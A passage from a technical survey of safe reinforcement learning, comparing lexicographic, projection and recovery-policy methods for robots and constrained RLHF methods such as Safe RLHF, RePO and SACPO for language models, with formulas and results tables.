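Mixing causes part of this loss, because the mixture in the example is only 76% as long as the trust region allows. The best full-length step with the same cost reduction would lose 0.125R instead of 0.5R. Wagner and colleagues give a formula for that step but avoid using it because they consider it numerically fragile for large networks.

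One of the two theorems they prove covers the practical update and assumes exact gradients, smooth objectives and a sufficiently small step. Under these assumptions, the cost falls whenever its gradient is not zero. The return does not fall if β is below 1, the reward gradient is not zero, and the cost step is at most 90 degrees from the reward gradient. The formula above shows that this last condition is slightly stricter than necessary.

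The other theorem concerns the exact update in problems with finitely many states and actions. For any starting policy and any β above 0 and up to 1, the expected cost converges to the lowest attainable value. If β is below 1, the return also converges to the highest value among policies with that lowest cost. This is the plain lexicographic optimum, so SB-TRPO would end at A among the three policies for the hazard field. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

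The proof of the cost result assumes, for contradiction, that the cost levels off above its minimum. Mixing the current policy with a better one then gives a policy inside the trust region with a lower cost. Repeatedly achieving even a fraction β of that reduction would eventually take the cost below the assumed level. The reward result requires β < 1, because β = 1 leaves no room for changes that do not help reduce the cost.

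In the room example, CPO never raises the robot's probability p of entering, but a smaller β makes this possible. Suppose that p and the probability q of an unsafe action inside both start at 0.5. For small steps, lowering q alone achieves 82% of the largest possible cost reduction, more than the 75% required, so the exact update can raise p from the start. The practical mixture first lowers p to about 0.43, then raises it once q has fallen below about 0.1.

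In theory, every β between 0 and 1 leads to the same policy, but in the experiments β determined how safe the final policy was. As Wagner and colleagues raised β from 0.6 to 0.9, reward fell and safety rose along a nearly straight line, and most competing methods fell below that line. In a finite training run, β therefore acts much like a weight on safety.

They conclude that the method is not overly sensitive to β, but the results for the version with learned critics suggest otherwise. On Point Goal, raising β from 0.75 to 0.8 increased the share of episodes without violations from 51% to 69% and cut the safe reward from 5.0 to 1.7. On Car Goal, the same change raised the share from 40% to 62% and cut the safe reward from 5.9 to 2.3.

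SB-TRPO does not directly support an arbitrary positive cost limit, because its update does not include one. If the cost were 10 and the limit 25, the next update would still have to lower the cost. A designer could remove this requirement when the cost is below 25, but that would reintroduce switching at the limit.

The method already behaves somewhat like a switching method, because when a batch contains no cost, the estimated cost gradient is zero and the update optimises only reward. On Car Circle, some policies that had almost eliminated violations temporarily became unsafe again. Wagner and colleagues explain that the update ignores how close a safe policy is to the unsafe region.

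### Projections that protect the higher priority

A different approach forbids any update that would make safety worse. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, apply it to any number of ranked objectives with gradients g₁, g₂, …, g_M, where g₁ has the highest priority. The update direction v is the one closest to g_M that satisfies

gᵢ·v ≥ 0 for every objective i.

No objective then gets worse to first order. With only safety and reward as objectives, v is the reward gradient if the two gradients do not conflict, and its projection g_r⁺ if they do. PCRPO projects both gradients and averages them, so a conflict slows progress on both objectives. In LPPG-RL, a conflict slows progress only on the lower-priority objective.

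The table compares the methods for gradients of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart, using the step lengths that their formulas give.

| Update | Change in return | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reward step | +1 | +0.5 |
| Recovery step | −0.5 | −1 |
| PCRPO, inside the band | +0.375 | −0.375 |
| SB-TRPO, β = 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| LPPG-RL, both objectives | +0.75 | 0 |

The LPPG-RL update protects the current level of safety but doesn't improve it, which is not enough if the policy starts out unsafe. Qiu and colleagues therefore add subproblem exploration. For each update, they draw a random number N between 1 and M, the number of objectives, and consider only the N highest-priority objectives. When N is 1, the update serves only the top priority, so with just safety and reward, about half of all updates would be recovery steps, even when the cost was already low. If no direction is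 permitted, the algorithm drops the lowest-priority of the N objectives and tries again.

This random schedule turned out to be essential. Qiu and colleagues tested the method on a flat map where an agent had to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal behind it, in that order of priority. They trained each method for a million steps with ten seeds. In the table below, a perfect score is 100 for staying on the map and 0 for avoiding the obstacle.

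| Method | Stay on the map | Avoid the obstacle | Reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |
| LPPG-RL without subproblem exploration | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| Lexicographic PPO (Skalse and colleagues) | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| Lexicographic projection (Tercan and Prabhu) | 100 | −19 | 714 |

Only the full method kept clear of the obstacle, and it gave up considerable reward to do so. With two ranked goals, LPPG-RL without the schedule earned 199 for the more important goal and 604 for the less important one, while the full method earned 587 and 459. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low score on the more important goal to biased gradient estimates. Early in training the agent visits few states, so an update can harm a higher priority without appearing to, and the agent then collects most of its experience near the less important goal.

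Even the full method did not always improve the top-priority objective. Qiu and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid with staying upright as the first priority, walking forwards second and saving energy third. Compared with ordinary PPO on a weighted sum, LPPG-RL raised the forward reward from 62 to 108 and cut the energy penalty from 27 to 16, but the reward for staying upright was slightly lower (543 compared with 571). With five seeds, this gap may be due to chance. Qiu and colleagues attribute it to the schedule, which devotes only part of training to each objective.

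The guarantee is also incomplete, because an update that preserves the cost to first order can still raise it, just as a straight step along the tangent of a circle leaves the circle. The convergence theorem of Qiu and colleagues therefore limits the step size to at most 2gᵢ·v/(Lᵢ|v|²) for every objective i, where Lᵢ bounds the curvature. But the updates that distinguish the method are those that need a projection, and for these gᵢ·v is zero for at least one objective, so the largest permitted step is zero and the theorem does not cover them.

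Of all these methods, LPPG-RL applies the ranking most strictly, since it allows no predicted loss of safety, however small, in exchange for higher return. In practice, the accuracy of the safety gradient estimate limits this protection.

### Approaching the limit from both sides

When the best policy lies on the limit, unused cost allowance means lost return. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat a cost below the limit as an error to correct, just like a cost above it. Their update direction is

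g_r⁺ + κ(Ĵ_c − d) · g_s/|g_s|,

where κ sets the strength of the correction and Ĵ_c is the estimated cost. The first term raises the return while leaving the cost unchanged to first order. The second lowers the cost when it is above the limit and raises it when it is below.

In the one-parameter example, the first term is zero because any change in x changes the cost. With a step size of 0.05 and κ = 1, x moves from 0 to 0.25, then to 0.375, and converges to the optimum at 0.5.

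But x would still converge to 0.5 if the return fell as x rose, even though a smaller x would then be both safer and more rewarding. The method assumes that no policy with the highest unconstrained return is feasible, a condition that Fan and colleagues state in their theorem on where the optimum lies. They also show that using up spare cost allowance raises the return locally only if reward and cost rise together.

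With exact gradients and some regularity conditions, the cost provably converges to the limit from either side, with an error bound of order 1/√T. If the parameters converge, then to first order, no small change to them that keeps the cost at the limit can raise the return. On one Safety-Gymnasium navigation task, the method earned more reward than the methods it was compared with and kept the cost closer to the limit.

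Updates that serve reward and safety together almost entirely give up the strict priority of safety. The policy still trains on reward when the cost is above its limit, and the update may raise the cost by design when it is below. This suits a budget for battery use better than a limit on the number of collisions. A policy held exactly at the limit also has no margin for estimation error, whereas a switch with hysteresis provides one by continuing recovery until the cost falls to a level below the limit.

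### Is gradient conflict the main problem?

PCRPO and ESPO are based on the premise that switching is inefficient because the reward and safety gradients conflict. At the constrained optimum, however, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so no projection can improve both objectives. A soft switch can still stop the policy from swinging back and forth, and the sigmoid does this without measuring the angle between the gradients.

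Strong conflicts may be uncommon further from the limit. They were rare in COX-Q's navigation tests, though those tests compared single actions rather than policy updates. On Car Circle, SB-TRPO's updates were at 60 to 70 degrees to the reward gradient, which suggests the same. With β = 0.75, the mixing formula produces such angles when the reward and cost steps are roughly 81 to 89 degrees apart, ignoring the difference between ordinary distance and KL divergence. By this estimate, the two aims were nearly unrelated on that task, so most updates could serve both. This compatibility, rather than any conflict, favours joint updates over recovery steps.

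The published comparisons do not isolate the benefit of resolving conflicts. CRPO has neither PCRPO's band nor its projections, so either could explain PCRPO's better results. Gu and colleagues compared PCRPO with a version that projects only the cost gradient, and PCRPO did better on the humanoid task. They did not report testing a plain average of the gradients inside the same band, which would be needed to measure the value of projecting at all.

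Fan and colleagues object that the angle between the reward and cost gradients does not show how far the policy is from the cost limit. If the limit is 25, a policy with a cost of 5 and one with a cost of 24 may have the same angle, but the first policy's cost can rise by 20 before reaching the limit and the second's by only 1. PCRPO's band accounts for this distance only coarsely, by sorting policies into three groups.

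Angles are also hard to estimate. In a network with thousands of parameters, noise pushes the measured angle towards 90 degrees, the threshold at which PCRPO changes its formula and ESPO changes its batch size. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that noise can also bias the combined update, because the same gradients determine both the directions and their weights. They rely on accurate value estimates to keep the noise small.

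The more basic difficulty is that the cost gradient contains little information when violations are rare. Wagner and colleagues point out that a robot in the Goal and Push tasks incurs no cost when it narrowly misses a hazard. A batch full of near misses therefore looks as safe as one in which the robot kept its distance, whichever kind of update follows.

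## Handing control to a recovery policy during an episode

Methods that switch between updates cannot intervene during an episode, so others keep a second policy that takes over whenever the robot is in danger. The switch depends on the robot's current state and sometimes also on the action it is about to take. Control can pass back and forth many times in one episode without changing either policy.

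### Two policies and a risk estimate

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained both policies and the switch between them from data. In their setting, a state either violates a constraint or does not, and a violation ends the episode. The method has five steps:

1. Collect examples of violations before training starts. For navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent at random and steered it into the nearest obstacle.
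2. Use these examples to train a risk critic, a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a violation.
3. Train a recovery policy to choose actions with a low estimated risk. This can be a network, or a planner that searches for safe actions using a learned model of the dynamics.
4. At every step of the real task, let the task policy propose an action. If its estimated risk is at most a threshold ε, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the recovery policy acts.
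5. Keep training the critic and both policies on the new experience.

The risk of taking action a in state s is

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · (the expected risk at the next step),

where c is 1 if s is a violation and 0 otherwise. With γ_risk = 1, this is the probability of ever violating the constraint. A smaller γ_risk makes distant violations count for less, so an unavoidable collision k steps ahead has a risk of γ_risk to the power k. On one navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues used γ_risk = 0.8 and ε = 0.3. The switch then responds to such a collision up to five steps ahead, because 0.8⁵ is 0.33 and 0.8⁶ is 0.26. Their settings for a maze, 0.5 and 0.15, give only two steps of warning. Like a hard switch, this rule gives safety strict priority, but it applies to single actions instead of updates.

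The tests covered six simulated tasks, with ten runs each. In one task, a gripper had to lift a red block without toplling its neighbours. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a real surgical robot that steered around obstacles using camera images, its ratio was about three times as high over three runs.

The ratio exaggerates small differences when violations are rare. The researchers added 1 to both counts, so 100 successes score 101 with no violations but about 50 with one. On the block task, though, Recovery RL with a planner had both more successes and fewer violations than every other method. It did much worse on that task with a network as the recovery policy. Most of the competing methods used the same risk critic and the same examples of violations, so the data alone do not explain the advantage.

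### Learning from actions the policy did not take

Suppose a walking robot begins to tip over. Its task policy selects a long stride, but the recovery policy makes it crouch instead, and the robot stays upright and goes on to earn reward. The learning algorithm must then assign credit for that reward to either the stride or the crouch.

Suppose the task policy proposes a stride and the recovery policy replaces it with a crouch. If the agent stores only the crouch, the task policy never learns what happens when it proposes a stride, and may keep proposing one. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the stride together with the outcome of the crouch. This relabelling treats the recovery policy as part of the environment, in which proposing a stride leads to a crouch. Without relabelling, their agent rarely completed the block task.

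Relabelling suits off-policy learners such as SAC, the algorithm used for the task policy. On-policy methods such as PPO are more sensitive to it, because their updates rely on batches in which actions occur as often as the current policy would choose them. If the task policy would crouch 10% of the time in a given state and the recovery policy always crouches there, relabelling the recovery policy's actions as the task policy's produces a batch with ten times as many crouches in that state as the task policy would choose.

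Importance sampling, the usual correction, weights each step by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, which is 0.1 here. This fails when the controls are continuous and the recovery policy is deterministic, because the recovery policy then puts all its probability on one exact action and has no density to divide by.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) argues that relabelling also biases on-policy updates. That seems too strong when the switch depends only on the state. The task policy's proposed action then has no effect on what follows, so the policy gradient from that step averages to zero. Relabelling adds noise, but no bias beyond that of PPO's usual approximations. Treating the recovery policy's crouch as the task policy's action does bias the update.

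Intervention also prevents the task policy from learning what its own actions would do once the robot begins to tip, so it may be unable to steady the robot if the recovery policy is later unavailable.

### Leaving recovery out of the gradient

SafeExplorer, a method by Daneshmand and colleagues, modifies PPO for robots that might fall. It measures how far the robot's height and tilt are from an upright pose, and defines the safe region as all states within a certain distance of that pose. When the robot leaves the region, a pretrained recovery policy controls the robot until it is back inside.

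The probability of an episode is a product of many factors: the starting state, the robot's dynamics, the task policy's choices inside the region and the recovery policy's choices outside it. Only the task policy's choices depend on its parameters θ, so the other factors drop out of the gradient:

∇J_mix = the expected value of R · Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ), summed over steps inside the safe region.

Here J_mix is the expected return of the two policies acting together, and R is the return of the whole episode. This masked gradient doesn't use the recovery policy's probabilities, so it also works when that policy is deterministic. Events during recovery still affect R, so an action that leads to a fall gets a lower score.

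The formula is exact only if the recovery policy stays fixed and the trigger depends on the state alone. Recovery RL meets neither condition, since its recovery policy keeps learning and its trigger depends on the proposed action.

SafeExplorer also calculates the value of a recovery instead of estimating it directly with the learned critic. It sets the reward during recovery to zero. If the robot returns to the safe region after k steps, the state where recovery began gets the value γᵏV, where V is the critic's estimate for the state where the robot re-enters that region. If the robot falls, the value is the discounted reward of the final step. These values are exact, apart from errors in V, when the dynamics and the recovery policy are deterministic.

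This rule gives the task policy an incentive to avoid recovery even when recovery always succeeds. With γ = 0.99, 95% of the later value remains after a 5-step recovery, about the average on one test robot, but only 20% remains after a 159-step recovery, the average on another.

The safe region is tiny at first, so the recovery policy handles almost every disturbance. As the region's radius steadily grows, the task policy handles more of them. SafeExplorer also trains the task policy to imitate the recovery policy's actions, but only from recoveries that brought the robot back into the region. This way, the task policy can learn something about states in which it never acts.

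### Falls and rewards with recovery on

Daneshmand and colleagues tested SafeExplorer on three simulated robots, with ten seeds each. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, Ant has four legs, and Go1 is a model of a commercial four-legged robot. Training lasted 8 million steps for HalfCheetah and Ant and 16 million for Go1.

The comparison included two older recovery methods, which the researchers rebuilt inside PPO with the same safe region and recovery policy. One relabels actions as Recovery RL does. The other, Safe Legged, also subtracts a penalty for each recovery step. The table gives the average number of falls over all of training, and the reward on Ant near the end of training with the recovery policy still active.

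| Method | HalfCheetah falls | Go1 falls | Ant falls | Ant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no recovery policy | 3,899 | 17,458 | 37,600 | 259 |
| Recovery RL, rebuilt in PPO | 1,298 | 1,753 | 51,987 | 76 |
| Safe Legged, rebuilt in PPO | 1,135 | 5,410 | 55,202 | 70 |
| CPO | 17 | 37,364 | 838 | 1,153 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 9 | 12,859 | 3,586 | 1,530 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 830 | 866 | 2,698 |

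Compared with ordinary PPO, SafeExplorer reduced falls by a factor of about 255 on HalfCheetah, 21 on Go1 and 43 on Ant. It also had the highest reward on Go1, at 5,509. On HalfCheetah, CPO and PPO with a multiplier, neither of which uses a recovery policy, had about as few falls as it did, but their rewards were 2,768 and 2,743, compared with SafeExplorer's 3,855.

These counts leave out falls from training the recovery policies, which came to 168 on HalfCheetah, 5,469 on Go1 and 17,723 on Ant. Including them cuts the reductions to factors of 21, 2.8 and 2.0. It also brings SafeExplorer's total on Ant to 18,589 falls, 22 times CPO's, though CPO earned less than half the reward. Counting all these falls is appropriate if the recovery policy also has to learn on a real robot and serves only one task. They matter less if that policy can learn in simulation, or if many later training runs share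 it.

The poor results of the rebuilt Recovery RL are weak evidence about the original method, because the rebuilt version lacks both the risk critic and the off-policy learning that relabelling was designed for.

The mask alone does not explain SafeExplorer's success either. A version that credited the task policy with recovery steps earned more reward than SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah (4,884) and Go1 (6,004), but fell 11 and 3.4 times as often. On Ant, variants that changed one part at a time gave the following results:

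| Version of SafeExplorer on Ant | Reward | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Mask and calculated recovery value, no imitation | 460 | 30,321 |
| Mask and imitation, learned critic | 2,866 | 662 |
| Calculated recovery value and imitation in separate runs, no mask | 382 and 395 | 13,655 and 24,584 |
| Complete method | 2,698 | 866 |

The task policy needed both the mask and the imitation to learn on Ant, while the calculated value made little difference. Without the mask, training failed because the recovery actions were extremely unlikely under the task policy, which made PPO's probability ratios enormous.

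Growing the region also mattered. With the radius fixed at its final size, Ant fell 25,700 times and earned a reward of only 469. With the radius fixed at a quarter of that size, it fell 4 times but earned 990. On Go1, however, a radius fixed at half the final size gave almost the same reward as the growing region, with fewer than half the falls.

### The same methods with recovery off

Rewards measured with the recovery policy on do not show whether the task policy has learned to stay upright, so Daneshmand and colleagues also tested the final task policies alone. These policies came from separate training runs with different region sizes, so their rewards are not directly comparable with those above. The fall counts are totals over the test episodes.

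| Method | HalfCheetah reward / falls | Ant reward / falls | Go1 reward / falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,525 / 232 | 299 / 939 | 3,555 / 1,113 |
| Recovery RL, rebuilt in PPO | 2,341 / 216 | 83 / 972 | 1,926 / 1,593 |
| Safe Legged, rebuilt in PPO | 4,756 / 196 | 70 / 974 | 126 / 1,951 |
| SafeExplorer | 4,585 / 52 | 3,124 / 90 | 4,821 / 912 |

On Ant, SafeExplorer's task policy clearly learned to walk without the recovery policy. On Go1, the task policy alone fell only 18% less often than PPO's, even though PPO had 21 times as many falls during training. Most of the safety on Go1 therefore came from the recovery policy, which would have to stay in place after training.

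A separate test at the original region sizes compared each trained policy with and without recovery. Without recovery, the return on Go1 fell from 5,384 to 4,800, and the robot had an average of 0.39 falls per episode. The return on HalfCheetah and Ant hardly changed. On HalfCheetah this is partly a result of the design, because the final safe region contains every state short of a fall, so the recovery policy can no longer act.

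### A fallback with a safety guarantee

Neither Recovery RL nor SafeExplorer guarantees a limit on violations during training. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proves such a limit for a method called SOOPER. SOOPER starts with a prior policy, which could come from a simulator or stored data, that is safe but earns little reward. It also learns a model of the robot's dynamics and estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are in each state.

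At step t, the robot carries out the learned policy's proposed action a only if

Cₜ + γᵗ · Q̄_c(s, a) < d,

where Cₜ is the discounted cost so far in the episode. Q̄_c is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes action a and then follows the prior policy. It includes an extra cost wherever the model is uncertain. If the condition fails, the prior policy acts instead.

For example, suppose the cost limit is 10 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 4. If taking a shortcut and then following the prior policy could add as much as 7, the total could exceed the limit, so the prior policy takes over. If taking a detour and then following the prior policy would add at most 5, the robot may take the detour. Every permitted action leaves enough room under the limit for the prior policy to finish the episode.

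With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost, though not always the actual cost, stays within the limit in every training episode. The proof makes four main assumptions:

- Random disturbances are independent and follow a normal distribution.
- The dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, and the designer knows bounds on how fast they change and how complex the dynamics are.
- The model's stated uncertainty covers the true dynamics.
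- The prior policy meets the limit under every model that seems plausible at the start, and its expected cost from any state is no higher than that of the best feasible policy.

The assumption about the prior policy is demanding because the learned policy may take the robot to places the prior policy would never have visited, and the prior policy has to be safe there too. SOOPER also can't learn under a limit of zero, because neither term on the left of the condition can be negative and the prior policy would therefore always act.

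SOOPER avoids the credit problem by training the learned policy inside its model. Simulated episodes end where the prior policy would take over, and the learned policy receives a cautious estimate of the return the prior policy would earn from there. The learned policy therefore learns to avoid a handover only where it can do better itself. SafeExplorer gives zero reward during recovery, which discourages handovers more strongly.

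The learned policy also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. As the uncertainty shrinks, the cost estimate becomes less pessimistic and the switch permits more actions. Wendl and colleagues prove that, over N episodes, the total shortfall in return compared with the best feasible policy is at most of order Γ^(7/2)·√N, where Γ measures how much the data from N episodes could reveal about the dynamics. The average shortfall per episode therefore tends to zero if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7). The proof also assumes that the best policy's cost is below the limit, by however small a margin.

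SOOPER kept the measured cost within the limit throughout training on five simulated tasks, with five seeds each. The prior policies came from simulators whose physics differed from the test conditions. SOOPER did at least as well as any competing method that also met the limit, including CRPO and a primal-dual method that started from the same prior policy. When trained directly on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, it roughly doubled the prior policy's reward over five runs while staying within the limit.

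These results are better evidence for the practical method than the theorem is, because the program estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, and the true dynamics may lie outside the range of their predictions.

### What a successful rescue depends on

If the switch detects a share p of dangerous situations in time and the recovery policy rescues the robot from a share q of those, the remaining share, 1 − pq, ends in a violation. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.97, that is about 8%. The number of violations also depends on how often the robot gets into danger, which can become more frequent when the task policy relies on the recovery policy.

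The rescue rate has to be measured from the states in which the switch actually happens. Daneshmand and colleagues replayed recoveries from such states in one training run per version, and the same Ant recovery policy succeeded 91% of the time with SafeExplorer but only 70% without the imitation. The version without imitation also left the safe region about twice as often.

A weak recovery policy can be worse than none. Daneshmand and colleagues tested three recovery policies on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot. They measured how often each policy rescued the robot from 200 states in which it would almost certainly fall if left alone, then used each policy in training with SafeExplorer.

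| Recovery policy | Falls in training | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 37,954 | 848 |
| Rescues 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| Rescues 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| Rescues 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

With the 72% policy, the robot fell about every 67 steps, compared with every 211 steps for PPO. The switch was set to fire early, so it kept handing control to a policy that often failed. The researchers recommend measuring the rescue rate before training, because it predicted these results better than the recovery policy's training return did.

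A recovery policy can only prevent violations if the agent switches to it in time. In the original Recovery RL experiments, 95% to 98% of violations on the block task happened with the recovery policy already in control, so it was either too weak or took over too late. On the surgical robot, every violation happened while the task policy was in control, because the risk critic had not detected the danger. Better recovery training might reduce violations on the block task, but the surgical robot needed a better risk estimate.

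On Walker2D, an earlier version of the switch also missed many falls. Its measure of distance from the upright pose reached at most about 0.55 for a collapsing robot, while the radius of the safe region grew well beyond that. In 61% of falls, the switch never fired during the episode. Daneshmand and colleagues rescaled the distance so that it reached about 1 at the moment of a fall. After this change, raising the radius setting from 0.2 to 0.8 increased falls from 9,634 to 29,984 with the 97% recovery policy.

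Switching to the recovery policy early also has drawbacks. At the safest setting, the recovery policy controlled the walker for 27% of the steps late in training, and the reward was a quarter lower than PPO's. With recovery turned off, the task policy's reward was only 260.

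## Safety priority in the training of language models

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a scoring network learns to predict their choices. Training then adjusts the language model to give answers that score highly.

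### A limit on harm scores

People want answers that are both helpful and harmless, and the two aims can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (2023) therefore scores them separately and balances them with a primal-dual method. For a prompt x and an answer y, the problem is

maximise E[R(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d,

where E is the average over prompts and answers, R the helpfulness score, C the harm score and d the limit. The reference model π_ref is the language model before this stage of training, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from it. A trust region limits each update, whereas this penalty limits the total drift. It discourages the model from exploiting mistakes in the scoring network.

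The theory has the same gaps as in robotics. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that standard primal-dual methods guarantee only average convergence, although developers deploy the last model. The model may also exceed its safety limits during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method intended to prevent this by keeping every policy it runs within those limits.

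Harm scores can be negative, unlike a robot's costs. An answer usually counts as safe if its score is zero or less, and the usual limit on the average score is also zero. A limit of zero rules out every violation by a robot, but it still allows some harmful answers from a language model, because negative scores can offset positive ones in the average.

### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

Suppose a model gives two answers, with harm scores of −3 and +2. The average is −0.5, so the safe answer offsets the harmful one and the model meets a limit of 0. A hard switch that tested this average would go on to maximise helpfulness. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this offsetting safety compensation. They replace each harm score C with the larger of C and 0, so the two answers score 0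 and 2. The average is then 1, and no number of very safe answers can bring it down to 0.

In one experiment, the starting model already met the average limit although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, but training on positive harm alone reduced the number of unsafe answers.

Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), both switches and weights. It sorts each batch into safe and unsafe answers. A safe answer contributes only its reward objective, L_r. An unsafe answer contributes

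(L_r − λL_c)/(1 + λ),

where L_c is the harm objective. With λ = 4, the answer that scored −3 trains the model on helpfulness alone, while the answer that scored +2 gives helpfulness a weight of 0.2 and harm a weight of 0.8. The switch therefore applies to single answers, and both kinds of answer contribute to the same update. RePO never drops reward entirely, so it doesn't give safety strict priority.

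After each update, λ rises in proportion to the batch's average positive harm, up to a cap. It can never fall because positive harm is never negative, and the same is true of a robot's multiplier under a limit of zero. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so its positive harm never reaches zero. Over a long training run, λ may therefore end at the cap, and the designer's choice of cap then determines the trade-off between reward and safety.

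Peng and colleagues trained two small language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harm. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, a stepwise method that Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*.

| Model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average harm | Safe answers, harm model | Safe answers, GPT-4 |
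|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca, SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama, SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

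The Safe RLHF version of Llama shows the offset, since its average harm score was far below zero even though 23% of its answers were unsafe. RePO was the safest method by every measure and slightly improved helpfulness.

The harm model's figures probably overstate RePO's safety, because the same model supplied the scores used in training. GPT-4 judged answers to a different set of prompts and rated 28% of those from the RePO-trained Alpaca model unsafe. The Alpaca comparison also used models published by the developers of Safe RLHF and SACPO, so their training may have differed in other ways.

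### One switch from reward to safety

SACPO trains the model for helpfulness until that stage is finished, then for safety. Both stages can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate scoring network. The justification for splitting the training comes from the form of the best policy. Without a harm limit, it is

π_r(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β),

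where ∝ means "proportional to". With a limit, it is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_r(y|x) · exp(−λ*C(x, y)/β),

where λ* is the optimal multiplier. The safety stage can therefore start from the model that the reward stage produced.

The order of the stages doesn't matter because each one multiplies the probabilities by its own factor. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a blunt answer and a cautious one. The reward stage multiplies the ratio of blunt to cautious by four and the safety stage divides it by eight, so the final ratio is 1 to 2. If the safety stage comes first, the ratio goes to 1 to 8 and then to 4 to 8, which is also 1 to 2.

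This theorem requires a drift penalty based on this form of KL divergence, since other measures of drift do not give factors that multiply. Some policy must also be strictly within the limit, which is easy to arrange with a model that refuses anything doubtful. Finally, each stage must reach its exact optimum, with the right value of λ. Real training only approximates this, so the order may still matter.

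The theorem is consistent with strict priority because SACPO adds the two aims together instead of ranking them. It maximises a weighted sum, with λ* setting the relative weight, and the sum is the same in either order, so training on safety first or last does not by itself give safety priority. Under strict priority, the higher aim restricts the options left for the lower one, so swapping them changes the result. Among the three robot policies, putting cost first selects A, which barely moves, while putting return first selects C, which drives almost straight to the goal.

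SACPO changes stage once and uses a λ chosen in advance, so it cannot respond to measured harm as a hard switch does. On Llama, it had the largest gain in helpfulness but its average harm was still above zero, which is the result that too small a λ would produce.

Wachi and colleagues report that SACPO made Alpaca both more helpful and more harmless than Safe RLHF did. In the results of Peng and colleagues, SACPO gave more safe answers than Safe RLHF according to GPT-4's ratings, but fewer according to the harm model's.

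### Strict priority in comparisons and rewards

Some developers build the ranking into the training data instead. In *SPA*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025) have a model write several answers to a prompt, score them for harmlessness and helpfulness, and write an improved answer. They then apply the plain lexicographic order to answers instead of policies, forming pairs in which the preferred answer is more harmless, or equally harmless and more helpful.

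However, the training step weakens the ranking because each pair's weight depends on the difference between the two answers' total scores. If the preferred answer scores 9 for harmlessness and 5 for helpfulness, and the other scores 7 for both, the totals are equal and the pair has a weight of zero, although a strict ranking favours the first answer.

On WildGuard, a set of difficult prompts, this training raised the harmlessness of Llama-3.1-8B from 8.22 to 8.85 out of 10 and its helpfulness from 6.09 to 6.22. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning reached 9.79 for harmlessness but only 3.20 for helpfulness. Most users would probably prefer the model with the more balanced scores, but the model from supervised fine-tuning ranks higher if safety has strict priority.

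*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) builds the priority on safety into the reward. A clearly unsafe answer gets zero reward however helpful it is, so helpfulness cannot compensate for harm within one answer, but it still can across answers. If a safe answer's reward is its helpfulness score, a model that is safe and fully helpful 90% of the time and unsafe 10% of the time averages 0.9, which is more than a model that is always safe but scores 0.8 for helpfulness.

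### When the harm scorer is biased

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, so the method needs no critic.

In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) added two limits to GRPO training of Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that reads images and text. The model was to help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of legitimate ones. A frozen 4-billion-parameter model estimated both rates, and each limit had its own multiplier. Han found that this method fails because the frozen model's estimates are biased and GRPO cancels the multipliers.

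The bias matters because the multiplier responds to the scorer's average, not the true rate. Let b be the amount by which the scorer overestimates the rate and ε the limit. If the multiplier settles between zero and its cap, the scorer's average equals ε, so the true rate is ε − b. The scorer estimated the refusal rate at 18% when it was 2%, so b was 0.16. With a limit of 10%, the true rate would have had to be −6%, which is impossible. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising although the model hardly ever refused a legitimate request, and this pressure against refusing undermined the limit on harm.

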